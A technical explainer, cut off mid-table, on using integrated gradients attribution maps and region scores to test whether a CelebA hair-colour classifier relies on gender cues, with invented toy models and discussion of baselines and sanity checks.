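# Attribution maps and the insertion game as tests of whether an image classifier relies on gender or hair

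## The question: does a hair-colour classifier use gender?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a probability for a label such as "blond hair". During training, the network adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of example photographs, and it can learn to use any property of those photographs that improves the match. If most blond people in the examples are women, signs of gender help predict the label, even though the label refers only to hair colour. A network that uses those signs can do very well on photographs resembling its examples and still fail on blond men.

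Hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs are a standard case for studying this problem. Two tools for examining it are integrated gradients, which score each pixel by its contribution to the prediction, and the insertion game, which reveals the pixels in order of importance and records how the prediction rises. The insertion game was designed to grade sets of pixel scores, so using it to judge a classifier takes some care.

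### The photographs and the four groups

The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity pictures released in 2015. Each picture has 40 true-or-false attributes, including "Blond Hair" and "Male". In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made hair colour the label to predict and treated gender as the feature correlated with it. Later papers have used the same setup, which *HSFM* (2026) calls a standard benchmark.

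The two attributes divide the pictures into four groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gives the group sizes for the training set, and *ExMap* (2024) gives them for the test set, which researchers use to evaluate the trained network.

| Group | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |
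| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 |

In the training set 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, and women make up 94% of the blond people. But non-blond women are the largest group, so a rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training photographs, while a rule that called nobody blond would be right on 85%. Gender therefore cannot replace hair colour in CelebA, but it can help in doubtful cases. When the hair is between light brown and blond, a network will be right more often if it leans towards "not blond" for a man.

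Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, makes the average error over all training photographs as small as possible. Blond men are fewer than one in a hundred of those photographs and hardly affect the average, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the network classifies least accurately. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this way. It reached 94.8% average accuracy on the test set and 41.1% on its worst group, which corresponds to 74 right answers on the 180 blond men. Its worst-group accuracy on the training photographs was 99.9%, so it had fitted the blond men there almost perfectly but misclassified most new ones.

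To fix this, they used Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), a training procedure that puts extra weight on the groups with the highest current error. On its own, it left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%. When they added strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that keep the network from fitting every training photograph, worst-group accuracy rose to between 86.7% and 88.9%, while average accuracy fell by one to three points. The photographs therefore contain enough information for the same kind of network to recognise blond hair on most men, but ordinary training failed to make good use of it.

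Delzer and Bender (2026) found a similar pattern under harsher conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained a smaller network from scratch on two selections of 1,000 CelebA pictures each, and obtained worst-group accuracies of 38.2% and 40.6%. These numbers are not directly comparable with those of 2019, because the selections were tiny and they had deliberately strengthened the correlation between hair colour and gender.

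Figures for ordinary training on the full set vary considerably. Sagawa and colleagues got 47.8% after a wider search over training settings. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) lists 47.2%, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists 57.6% for a version that uses group labels to choose the settings. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) tests a range of learning rates and penalties on large weights, and only two combinations brought ordinary training above 60%. Some of this spread is chance, because with 180 men the standard deviation of the estimate is almost four points. Tuning probably accounts for much of the rest. All of these results still show a gap between the average and the worst group.

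### Spurious features and reliance

A *spurious feature* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Gender is a spurious feature for the label "blond hair". A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. A correlation between a feature and the label in the training data does not guarantee that a particular model relies on that feature.

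Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, compared the average pixel scores of different image parts for ordinarily trained networks on two other collections. In Waterbirds, where the background (water or land) correlates with the type of bird, the bird scored higher than the background. In Dominoes, which joins a picture of an object to a handwritten digit, the digit scored higher, although only the object determines the label. They conclude that the network favours whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole collection. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, an ordinarily trained network that predicts gender in CelebA, with hair colour as the correlated feature, reaches 87.2% on its worst group, so the correlation does far less damage than when the network predicts hair colour from the same photographs.

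The lower accuracy on blond men does not quite establish reliance on gender either, though it is strong circumstantial evidence. Gender is not the only difference between the two groups. The training set has sixteen times as many blond women as blond men, and the men's hair is often shorter, so their photographs show less blond hair. To meet the definition, one would have to change only the signs of gender in a photograph.

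Gender is also hard to change on its own, because no single patch of the image contains it. Delzer and Bender describe it as a bundle of simpler cues, including beard, makeup, hairstyle, and the shape of the chin and eyebrows. One of these cues can partly substitute for gender. When Sagawa and colleagues reran Group DRO with "Wearing Lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes in place of gender, it still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when they used gender.

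Noohdani and colleagues distinguish spurious *parts* (other regions of the image, such as the background) from spurious *attributes* (other properties of the same object, such as the colour of a digit). Gender cues in a hair-colour task can be of either kind. A beard or lipstick occupies different pixels from the hair, but the hair's length and style occupy the same pixels as its colour. A map of pixel scores therefore cannot show by itself whether high scores on the hair are due to its colour or its style.

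Papers in this field often describe a model as "attending to" a region, which here means that the region influences the model's output. This is unrelated to the attention mechanism that transformers, another family of neural networks, use to weight the parts of their input.

### What the labels record

CelebA's "Male" attribute records an annotator's judgement of a photograph, not how the person in it identifies. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adults. But CelebA's creators mention only "a professional labeling company", as *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) points out, and do not explain how the company worked.

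Wu and colleagues checked the labels for consistency. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the pictures and disagreed about blond hair in 101 cases and about gender in 23. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection, the existing labels contradict each other on blond hair in 112 pairs and on gender in 12. Annotators therefore apply "blond" less consistently than "male", which may be one reason why a network learning to predict blond hair would rely on gender.

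They also estimated from a sample that 4.2% of the pictures marked male were mislabelled, compared with 0.18% of those marked not male. Even a 4.2% error rate could matter for blond men because they are a very small group. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 68,261 training pictures marked male would show women. If those women were blond as often as other women, about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women. This rough estimate is quite possibly too high. Random errors at that rate would have produced well over a hundred contradictions among the duplicates, but Wu and colleagues found 12, so either the errors repeat across copies of the same face or the sampled rate is too high.

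Hair labels contain errors too. Among the mistakes of a network with 89% worst-group accuracy, *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* finds blond people whom CelebA labels as non-blond, so a classifier that judged hair perfectly would still score below 100%.

### Why look inside the model

Measuring accuracy on groups such as blond men can expose a classifier's reliance on gender without looking at pixels. It is one of the better ways to confirm a suspicion, but somebody has to label the groups first. CelebA includes a gender attribute, but Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available in practice. They tried to recover the groups automatically by clustering maps of pixel scores, but for the hair-colour task they could not get groups good enough to use.

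Even correct labels help little when a rare group has very few pictures. In the same study, the validation set (the photographs reserved for choosing between versions of a model) had two pictures for each rare group, so accuracy on each of those groups could only be 0, 50 or 100%. Both hair-colour networks had a worst-group accuracy of 50% on the validation set and about 40% on a much larger test set.

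Testing on labelled groups also reveals only failures in groups that someone chose to label. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) plots a hair-colour classifier's internal representation of the photographs in two dimensions. The plot shows that the classifier performs poorly on blond men, as expected, and also on blond women playing sports, a group for which CelebA has no attribute.

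The most basic reason is that the two features may coincide in all the data anyone has. *HSFM* approaches this case with a modified CelebA that has 5,000 training pictures each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. Suppose that those last 200 pictures were missing too. One network might then judge the hair and another the face, and the two would be *behaviourally identical* on that collection, meaning that they would give the same answer on every photograph in it. They would also have the same accuracy, both on average and on each of the two remaining groups. More photographs from the same source would not help, because each would again show a blond woman or a non-blond man. To tell the networks apart, a tester has to examine how they compute their answers or make photographs that the collection lacks.

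Photos of blond men can be found, so we can check whether a hair-colour classifier uses gender. This makes hair colour a convenient case for trying out methods. In other fields the missing case may be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender describe microscope images of tissue from two hospitals whose staining differs in tint, and imagine that one hospital mostly screens healthy people while the other mostly treats cancer. A network could learn to predict cancer from the tint, and testing it on images from the same two hospitals would not reveal this.

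A harder objection is that looking inside the network helps only if its internal quantities are less ambiguous between hair and gender than its answers are. Whether they are depends largely on the pair of features being compared. Hair and face mostly occupy different parts of the picture, so scores for individual pixels have a fair chance of distinguishing them, with hairstyle as the main exception.

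### Two invented classifiers

A small artificial example makes these ideas exact. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let *h* stand for hair colour, with *h* = 1 for blond and *h* = 0 for dark. Let *f* stand for the cues in the face, with *f* = 1 for cues typical of women in the training photographs and *f* = 0 for cues typical of men. Each model adds up its evidence into a number called the logit, *z*:

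- Model A: *z* = −3 + 5*h* + 1*f*
- Model B: *z* = −3 + 1*h* + 5*f*

The probability of "blond" is then 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), so a logit of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive logit gives a value near 1, and a large negative logit gives a value near 0. The results for the four possible people are as follows.

| Person | *h* | *f* | Model A: logit | Model A: probability | Model B: logit | Model B: probability |
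|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Dark-haired man | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Blond man | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Dark-haired woman | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |

Models A and B give the same outputs on a collection of blond women and dark-haired men. Their training error is therefore the same on every photograph, so training on this collection does not favour A over B. A single photograph of a blond man is enough to tell them apart, because A gives him 0.88 and B gives him 0.12.

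Model B is an exaggeration. On the real CelebA, it would label all 71,629 non-blond women in the training set as blond, and ordinary training would soon correct this. A network trained on CelebA would probably fall somewhere between the two models: it would rely mostly on hair and use the face to decide doubtful cases.

Both models rely on the face under the definition of reliance, because changing *f* alone moves A's logit by 1 and B's by 5. For a blond person, this change lowers A's probability from 0.95 to 0.88 and B's from 0.95 to 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5 for "blond", A classifies all four people correctly and has a worst-group accuracy of 100%, so counting right and wrong answers cannot reveal its small reliance on the face.

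## Computing an integrated gradients map of a face

The formulas for models A and B show how heavily each model weighs hair and face. A trained network has no such formula because its inputs are pixels, rather than one number for hair and another for the face. An *attribution map*, which scores each pixel of one photograph for one output, is meant to provide comparable information. Models A and B are small enough that their integrated gradients (IG) scores can be checked by hand.

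### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest scores come from the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the output would change if one pixel value rose slightly and the others stayed fixed, computed for every pixel value. Training software already computes gradients, so they take almost no extra work. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, and multiplying each weight by its input gives that input's contribution. For the blond woman (*h* = 1, *f* = 1), multiplying the gradient of model A's logit by the inputs gives 5 for hair and 1 for the face.

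The same method goes wrong when applied to the probability. Model A gives the blond woman a probability of 0.95. Each feature's gradient is its weight multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), and that factor is 0.045 here, so hair scores 0.23 and the face 0.05 (the unrounded scores add up to 0.27). But a dark-haired man, with both features at 0, gets a probability of only 0.05, and the two features together raise it by 0.91. The gradient at the endpoint misses most of that rise because the probability curve has already flattened so close to 1.

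Researchers call this flattening *saturation*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, gives the extreme case of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though the output depends only on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows saturation in Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. As a photograph brightened from black to its normal appearance, the output for the correct class rose early and then barely moved.

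IG avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way. The tester first chooses a reference image, called the *baseline*, that stands for missing information. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, averages each pixel's gradient over the journey, and multiplies the average by the distance that the pixel value has travelled:

IG_*i*(*x*) = (*x*_*i* − *x′*_*i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*_*i* dα

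Here *F* is the output to explain, *x* the photograph, *x′* the baseline and *i* one pixel value; α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. A colour picture has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Computers replace the integral with a sum over *m* equally spaced steps:

IG_*i*(*x*) ≈ (*x*_*i* − *x′*_*i*) × (1/*m*) × Σ_(*k* = 1 to *m*) ∂*F*(*x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*_*i*

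The scores of all pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. This property, called *completeness*, follows from calculus. At each point of the path, the output changes at a rate found by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the speed at which that pixel changes, then summing over all pixels. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.4 on the logit means that the method attributes 0.4 units of the change in the logit to this pixel value.

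For the blond woman, with the dark-haired man (*h* = 0, *f* = 0) as the baseline, the logit's gradients are the same all along the path. IG therefore gives these scores:

| Model | Hair | Face | Sum | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 − (−3) = 6 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 − (−3) = 6 |

The two models give identical outputs for this woman, but their IG scores differ. The constant −3 gets no score because it is present at both ends of the path. For model A's probability, IG gives 0.75 to hair and 0.15 to the face. These scores add up to 0.91 before rounding, so they include the part that the plain gradient missed.

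The tester can also use completeness to check whether *m* is large enough. On model A's probability, a single step reproduces the faulty 0.27, two steps give 0.89, and ten come within 0.3% of the true change. Real networks have far rougher outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum with the true difference every time and to increase *m* if the two don't match. This comparison tests only the arithmetic. Scores can have the right total and still be assigned to the wrong pixels, and completeness holds for any baseline, including a bad one.

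### Choosing the baseline

Because the formula multiplies by (*x*_*i* − *x′*_*i*), a pixel value that equals the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the network uses it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition, since it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. In a test of hair colour, a black baseline shrinks the attributions of dark hair, and also of dark beards, eyebrows and eye make-up, which are some of the cues to gender. If a blond strand has brightness 0.8 and a beard 0.1, the formula multiplies the strand's average gradient by 0.8 and the beard's by 0.1, so a classifier that relied on beards could look as though it relied on hair.

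Starting the path from black also causes a problem for hair colour. Halfway along the path, the photograph is at half brightness, which makes blond hair look brown. Darkening a photograph of a teapot does not change what the object is, but for hair colour the black baseline resembles one of the two possible answers. Some of the score on blond hair will therefore reflect only that the hair is not black.

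Many testers who believe they are using a black baseline are using a grey one. Software usually prepares a photograph by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation, so an input of all zeros represents the average colour. With the averages commonly used for networks trained on ImageNet (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1), that colour is a medium grey, and black is about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8. An all-zero baseline therefore gives medium-grey pixels scores near zero. Dark hair can receive a score, but its pixel values are below the baseline, so the gradient is multiplied by a negative number and the sign of the score means something different from what the tester expects.

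Model B illustrates how much the baseline can change the interpretation. The table gives its logit scores for all four people, first with the dark-haired man as the baseline and then averaged over four runs, each with a different person as the baseline.

| Person | Hair and face, dark-haired man as baseline | Hair and face, average over four baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 1 and 5 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
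| Blond man | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and −2.5 |
| Dark-haired woman | 0 and 5 | −0.5 and 2.5 |
| Dark-haired man | 0 and 0 | −0.5 and −2.5 |

Model B gives the blond man a probability of only 0.12 because of his face. With the dark-haired man as the baseline, the blond man's face scores 0, since the two men's faces are the same. A tester would see only hair on that map. The averaged baselines give his face −2.5. Both sets of scores are complete and correct, but the first compares him with a dark-haired man and the second compares him with the whole group.

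Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a constant colour:

- The *maximum-distance* baseline moves every pixel value to whichever end of its range is farther away. No pixel can score zero by coincidence, but the result is a kind of negative of the photograph and still contains much of its information.
- A *blurred* copy of the photograph removes detail in a way that people find natural. It favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
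- *Random noise*, either uniform or centred on the photograph, has no colour of its own. Individual pixels can still match it by chance, so one run leaves accidental gaps.
- *Averaging* over many baselines fills these gaps. When the baselines are training photographs, the method is called expected gradients.

A blurred baseline is a poor choice for testing reliance on hair colour. Blurring leaves the colour of large areas almost unchanged, so a blurred photograph of a blond person still shows blond hair. The network may already classify the baseline as blond, in which case hair colour contributes little to the difference in output between the baseline and the photograph. That difference comes instead from fine detail such as stubble, eyelashes and the edges of strands. A blurred baseline therefore probably understates the importance of blond hair, which a black baseline probably exaggerates.

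Other photographs of faces seem to be better baselines, particularly if the faces sit in roughly the same position, because the method then mostly compares hair with hair and chins with chins. The scores add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains. But Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum converges more slowly, since the computer has to sample baselines as well as steps. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that the method often overstates the importance of irrelevant background, which is a concern with celebrity photographs because their backgrounds vary a good deal.

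No test has settled which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with an average colour or a blurred copy, and measured how far the logit fell. Baselines made from training photographs or uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that such a test favours baselines similar to whatever it puts in place of the removed pixels. For a hair-colour classifier, it is safer to compute the map with at least two very different baselines, such as black and a set of training photographs, and to distrust any finding that appears with only one of them.

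### Which output to explain, and with which sign

IG can explain either the logit or the probability. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit times *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and less than 0.01 when it is 0.99. A map of the probability therefore reflects mainly the part of the path where the probability is near 0.5, while a map of the logit weights all parts equally. In models A and B, the proportions are 5 to 1 either way. In a deep network, the relative influence of hair and face may change along the path, in which case the two maps can give different proportions.

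The logit also separates predictions whose probabilities are nearly equal. When the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the logit rises from 4.6 to 6.9. But using the logit removes only the flattening caused by the final conversion to a probability. Earlier layers can also saturate, so the tester still needs to integrate gradients along the path.

A classifier with many classes has one output for each, and the tester explains the output for the predicted class. Many hair-colour classifiers instead have a single output, the logit *z* for "blond", and predict "not blond" when *z* is below zero. In *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) handle this case by explaining *z* when the prediction is positive and −*z* when it is negative. They used this method for class activation maps, a coarser kind of map computed from a network's late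 layers, but it also works for IG, where switching from *z* to −*z* reverses the sign of every score.

Zhang and colleagues write their rule as the gradient of |*z*|, the absolute value of the logit. That works for their maps, which use the gradient only at the photograph. It can fail badly with IG, because the logit may change sign along the path. From the dark-haired man to the blond woman, |*z*| falls from 3 to 0 and rises back to 3, so both hair and face would score zero. The tester has to choose the sign from the prediction for the photograph and keep it for the whole path.

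If the network has one output for "blond" and another for "not blond", its probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the map should explain that difference. Either logit may rise for reasons that raise the other just as much, which leaves the answer unchanged.

The advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero also works less well in two-class problems. In a network with 1,000 classes, a black image can score near zero for almost all of them. With two classes, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a baseline that scores near zero for "blond" scores near 1 for "not blond". For a "not blond" prediction, the output then barely changes between the baseline and the image, so the map's positive and negative scores largely cancel.

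Even with the right sign, maps of the more common answer may be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues studied a network that predicts all 40 CelebA attributes at once, using 10,458 frontal faces from the test set. For many unevenly distributed attributes, the maps of the more common answer highlighted the corners of the picture or nothing at all. They suggest that the network gives this answer by default, through a constant added in its last layer, and that the corners, which contain no useful information, serve as another constant. For "Heavy Makeup", 62% of the map's total fell within the expected region when the network predicted make-up, but only 24% when it predicted none. After they retrained the network with weights that balance the two answers, these figures rose to 68% and 59%.

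"Not blond" is the more common answer in CelebA, so its maps may have the same problem. IG gives no score to a constant, such as the −3 in models A and B. Maps of photographs that the network classifies as blond are therefore likely to be more informative. But the network's errors on blond men are "not blond" predictions, so a tester who wants to explain them has to use the maps that are probably less informative.

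The scores can be positive or negative, but much published work discards the sign. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, add up each pixel's three colour scores, take the absolute value, and clip the top 1% so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they explained a network that grades eye disease, showing positive scores in green and negative scores in red. The edges of lesions were positive and their interiors negative, a pattern that absolute values would have hidden.

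The question about gender requires keeping the sign of each score. If a blond man's beard lowers the logit for "blond", its score is negative. Taking absolute values would make both his hair and his beard appear bright, as though both supported "blond". Completeness would also be lost, because the absolute scores no longer add up to the change in the output. The result also depends on whether the colour scores are summed before or after taking absolute values. For a pixel with scores of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, summing first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 0.8.

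### Noise and the choice of path

IG maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high scores scattered over pixels that seem irrelevant. *Guided Integrated Gradients*, by Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, traces part of this noise to the path. In one of its examples, the output hardly changes after the first 30% of the path, while the gradients of individual pixels remain large. Completeness means that the contributions from the rest of the path nearly cancel across the whole image, but the contributions to a single pixel need not cancel. Gradients at neighbouring steps are similar, so a pixel that gets a meaningless score at one step tends to get more of it at the next.

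*SmoothGrad* reduces the visual noise in a map without removing its cause. It makes several copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. Averaging tends to cancel scores that depend on the exact pixel values, while broad patterns remain. When SmoothGrad is applied to IG, the scores add up to the mean output over the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline. If the noise lowers the network's confidence, this total will differ from the clean photograph's output minus the baseline output. A tester who uses SmoothGrad should run the completeness check on each copy before averaging.

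Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, changes the path. At each step, it takes the pixel values that have not yet reached their final level and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients towards the photograph. This keeps the path away from regions with steep, irrelevant gradients. Completeness still holds, since it holds for any path between the two images. Guided IG is slower than following the straight line, because each step depends on the previous one and the steps for one image cannot run in parallel. The path can also pass through images unlike any photograph. To limit this, the tester can set *anchors*, points at which the path has to return to the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that Guided IG beat related methods in nearly all of their experiments.

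The choice of path changes the scores for model A's probability. Guided IG changes the face first because it has the smaller gradient, and the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12. Changing the hair then raises it to 0.95. The face therefore scores 0.07 and the hair 0.83, compared with 0.15 and 0.75 on the straight path. Both pairs have the same total. The face scores about twice as much on the straight path because part of its change happens while the probability is near 0.5, where it responds most strongly. Removing the face cues from the blond woman lowers her probability by 0.07, so in this example Guided IG comes closer to the definition of reliance. For the logit, every path gives the hair 5 and the face 1. This is another argument for using the logit, though a deep network's logit will not be as simple as this one.

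Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by requiring that two inputs get equal scores if they play exactly the same role in a model and have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Among methods that fix one path in advance, only the straight line guarantees this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result depends on which methods are compared. The theorem doesn't cover Guided IG, because its path depends on the model, but Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG also treats such inputs equally. Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss averaging over all orders in which the inputs could change one at a time. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and inputs of 1 and 3, IG gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the averaging method splits it equally. They call it "somewhat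 subjective" to prefer either answer.

### Comparing the map with that of a randomised network

A map can look convincing even when it does not reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same photograph. If the two maps match, the method does not depend on what the network learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, in 17 stages for Inception v3, and randomised one layer at a time in a separate experiment.

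They compared the maps by eye and with several measures, including the *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The plain gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed.

After several stages of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the IG map, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs kept, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the top layers. The results were similar when they trained networks on shuffled labels. The shape of a handwritten digit remained visible in the IG map, but many scores changed sign.

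The outline comes from the factor (*x*_*i* − *x′*_*i*), which does not depend on the network's weights. With a black baseline, this factor is the photograph itself, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the picture. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) illustrates this with gradient times input, which has a similar factor. For a picture of the digit 3, the maps for the network's different digit outputs all show a 3. *GANMEX* attributes the problem to single-colour baselines.

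The argument over IG began before that paper, when Adebayo and colleagues claimed in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of IG's inventors, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), using handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such a picture are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for every network, and the shared zeros alone push the correlation of absolute scores close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left these pixels out, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, the same as they got by multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it was 0. They said this did not show that IG was trustworthy,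 only that the evidence against it was weak.

The fuller paper of October 2018 responded to these objections by reporting results with and without signs. The two sides' results largely agree that signed IG scores depend on the learned weights, while pictures of absolute scores can look nearly the same without those weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed the role of the multiplier by leaving it out. The maps then looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was roughly half that of the full IG maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplier. Maps without it no longer satisfy completeness, so they are more useful for comparison than as a replacement.

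Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later criticised the check itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that its result depends on the pictures. If an image contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, so the similarity does not discredit the method. They combined pairs of photographs into pictures in which only one photograph determined the label, such as an espresso next to a baboon. On these, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the check. They did not test IG, but their point applies to portraits, where the face always fills the middle of the frame.

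Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the check. First, it rewards noisy methods, and a map of pure noise does extremely well because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so pixels that the lower layers ignore stay irrelevant, and a faithful map should stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions and recorded how the output changed, guided backpropagation did clearly better than IG, the reverse of the check's ranking. They conclude that nobody should use the check alone to choose between methods.

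*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes passing the randomisation check as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For a hair-colour classifier, the check is most useful when the map emphasises hair. The tester keeps the photograph, the baseline and the chosen output fixed, randomises the network several times, and computes the map each time. With a black baseline, absolute scores from a random network will probably still highlight blond hair because it is bright. If the trained network's map favours the hair no more than these random maps do, the emphasis on hair comes from the photograph and the baseline and is not evidence that the classifier uses hair.

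## Turning the map into a number for hair and face

A map that favours the hair more than the maps of randomised networks do is evidence about only one photograph. Papers often print a few such maps and leave readers to judge the whole classifier from them. Delzer and Bender explain that this is risky because a classifier may rely on a spurious feature only in the photographs that contain it, and its maps for all the others will look sensible. Their example is a network that recognises smiles in watermarked CelebA pictures, where the watermark was usually bolder on the smiling faces. Some of its maps highlight the mouth, but in other pictures the bold watermark counts so strongly towards "smiling" that the shape of the mouth hardly matters.

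If a hair-colour classifier used the face in only 5% of photographs, ten randomly chosen maps would have a 60% chance of including none of those cases, and the tester would need 59 maps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A bright chin in one map is also hard to interpret without knowing how bright chins usually are. Calculating the same number for every photograph lets the tester compare groups of people, networks and baselines.

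### From pixel scores to region scores

The calculation needs a mask for each region, a record of which pixels belong to it. CelebAMask-HQ, a companion to CelebA, provides masks of 19 components, including hair, skin, nose and hats, for 30,000 of the pictures. For other photographs the tester can use a face parser, a network that assigns each pixel to a part of the face. The tester then decides which parts count as "face". Eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and skin are obvious choices, but beards are harder to place because parsers often have no class for them. A parser may label a beard as skin or, worse, as hair, in which case the beard's scores would be counted as scores for head hair.

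Next, the tester adds up the scores within each mask. Because IG satisfies completeness, the sums for hair, face and everything else add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline. This works only if the scores keep their signs. Taking absolute values also lets noise build up in large regions. If 400 background pixels each score +0.05 or −0.05 at random, their signed sum will typically be about 1 in size, while their absolute scores will add up to 20.

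However, signed sums don't convert well into percentages. When IG averages over the four baselines, model B's scores for the blond man are 0.5 for hair and −2.5 for the face, a total of −2. The hair's share would be −25% and the face's 125%. It is clearer to report each region's positive and negative sums separately, and to calculate shares only from scores of one sign.

A region can have a large sum just because it has many pixels, so the tester divides each sum by the region's pixel count, or compares the region's share of the attribution with its share of the picture. Hair that covers 40% of the picture and receives 48% of the attribution has a ratio of 1.2. A map with the same score everywhere would give a ratio of 1. Maps of randomised networks give a better reference level than 1, because IG multiplies the picture's brightness into those maps too.

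Finally, the tester averages the scores over photographs, separately for each combination of hair colour and gender, because blond men are so rare in CelebA that an overall average would barely reflect them. People without visible hair need a separate rule because their hair mask is empty. Using CelebA's labels, Noohdani and colleagues counted 8.2% of non-blond people as bald or wearing a hat, compared with 0.6% of blond people. If the tester entered a zero for every empty mask, the average hair score of the non-blond groups would fall for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

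### Three measures that can disagree

Besides the share of attribution and the attribution per pixel, many studies measure the overlap between the brightest part of a map and a mask. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

An invented photograph shows how far these measures can diverge. It has 1,000 pixels, of which 400 show hair, 200 the face and 400 the background. The scores are all positive and add up to 100. In the hair, 80 pixels score 0.5 each and the other 320 score 0.025 each. Each face pixel scores 0.2 and each background pixel scores 0.03.

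| Measure | Hair | Face | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution | 48% | 40% | Hair |
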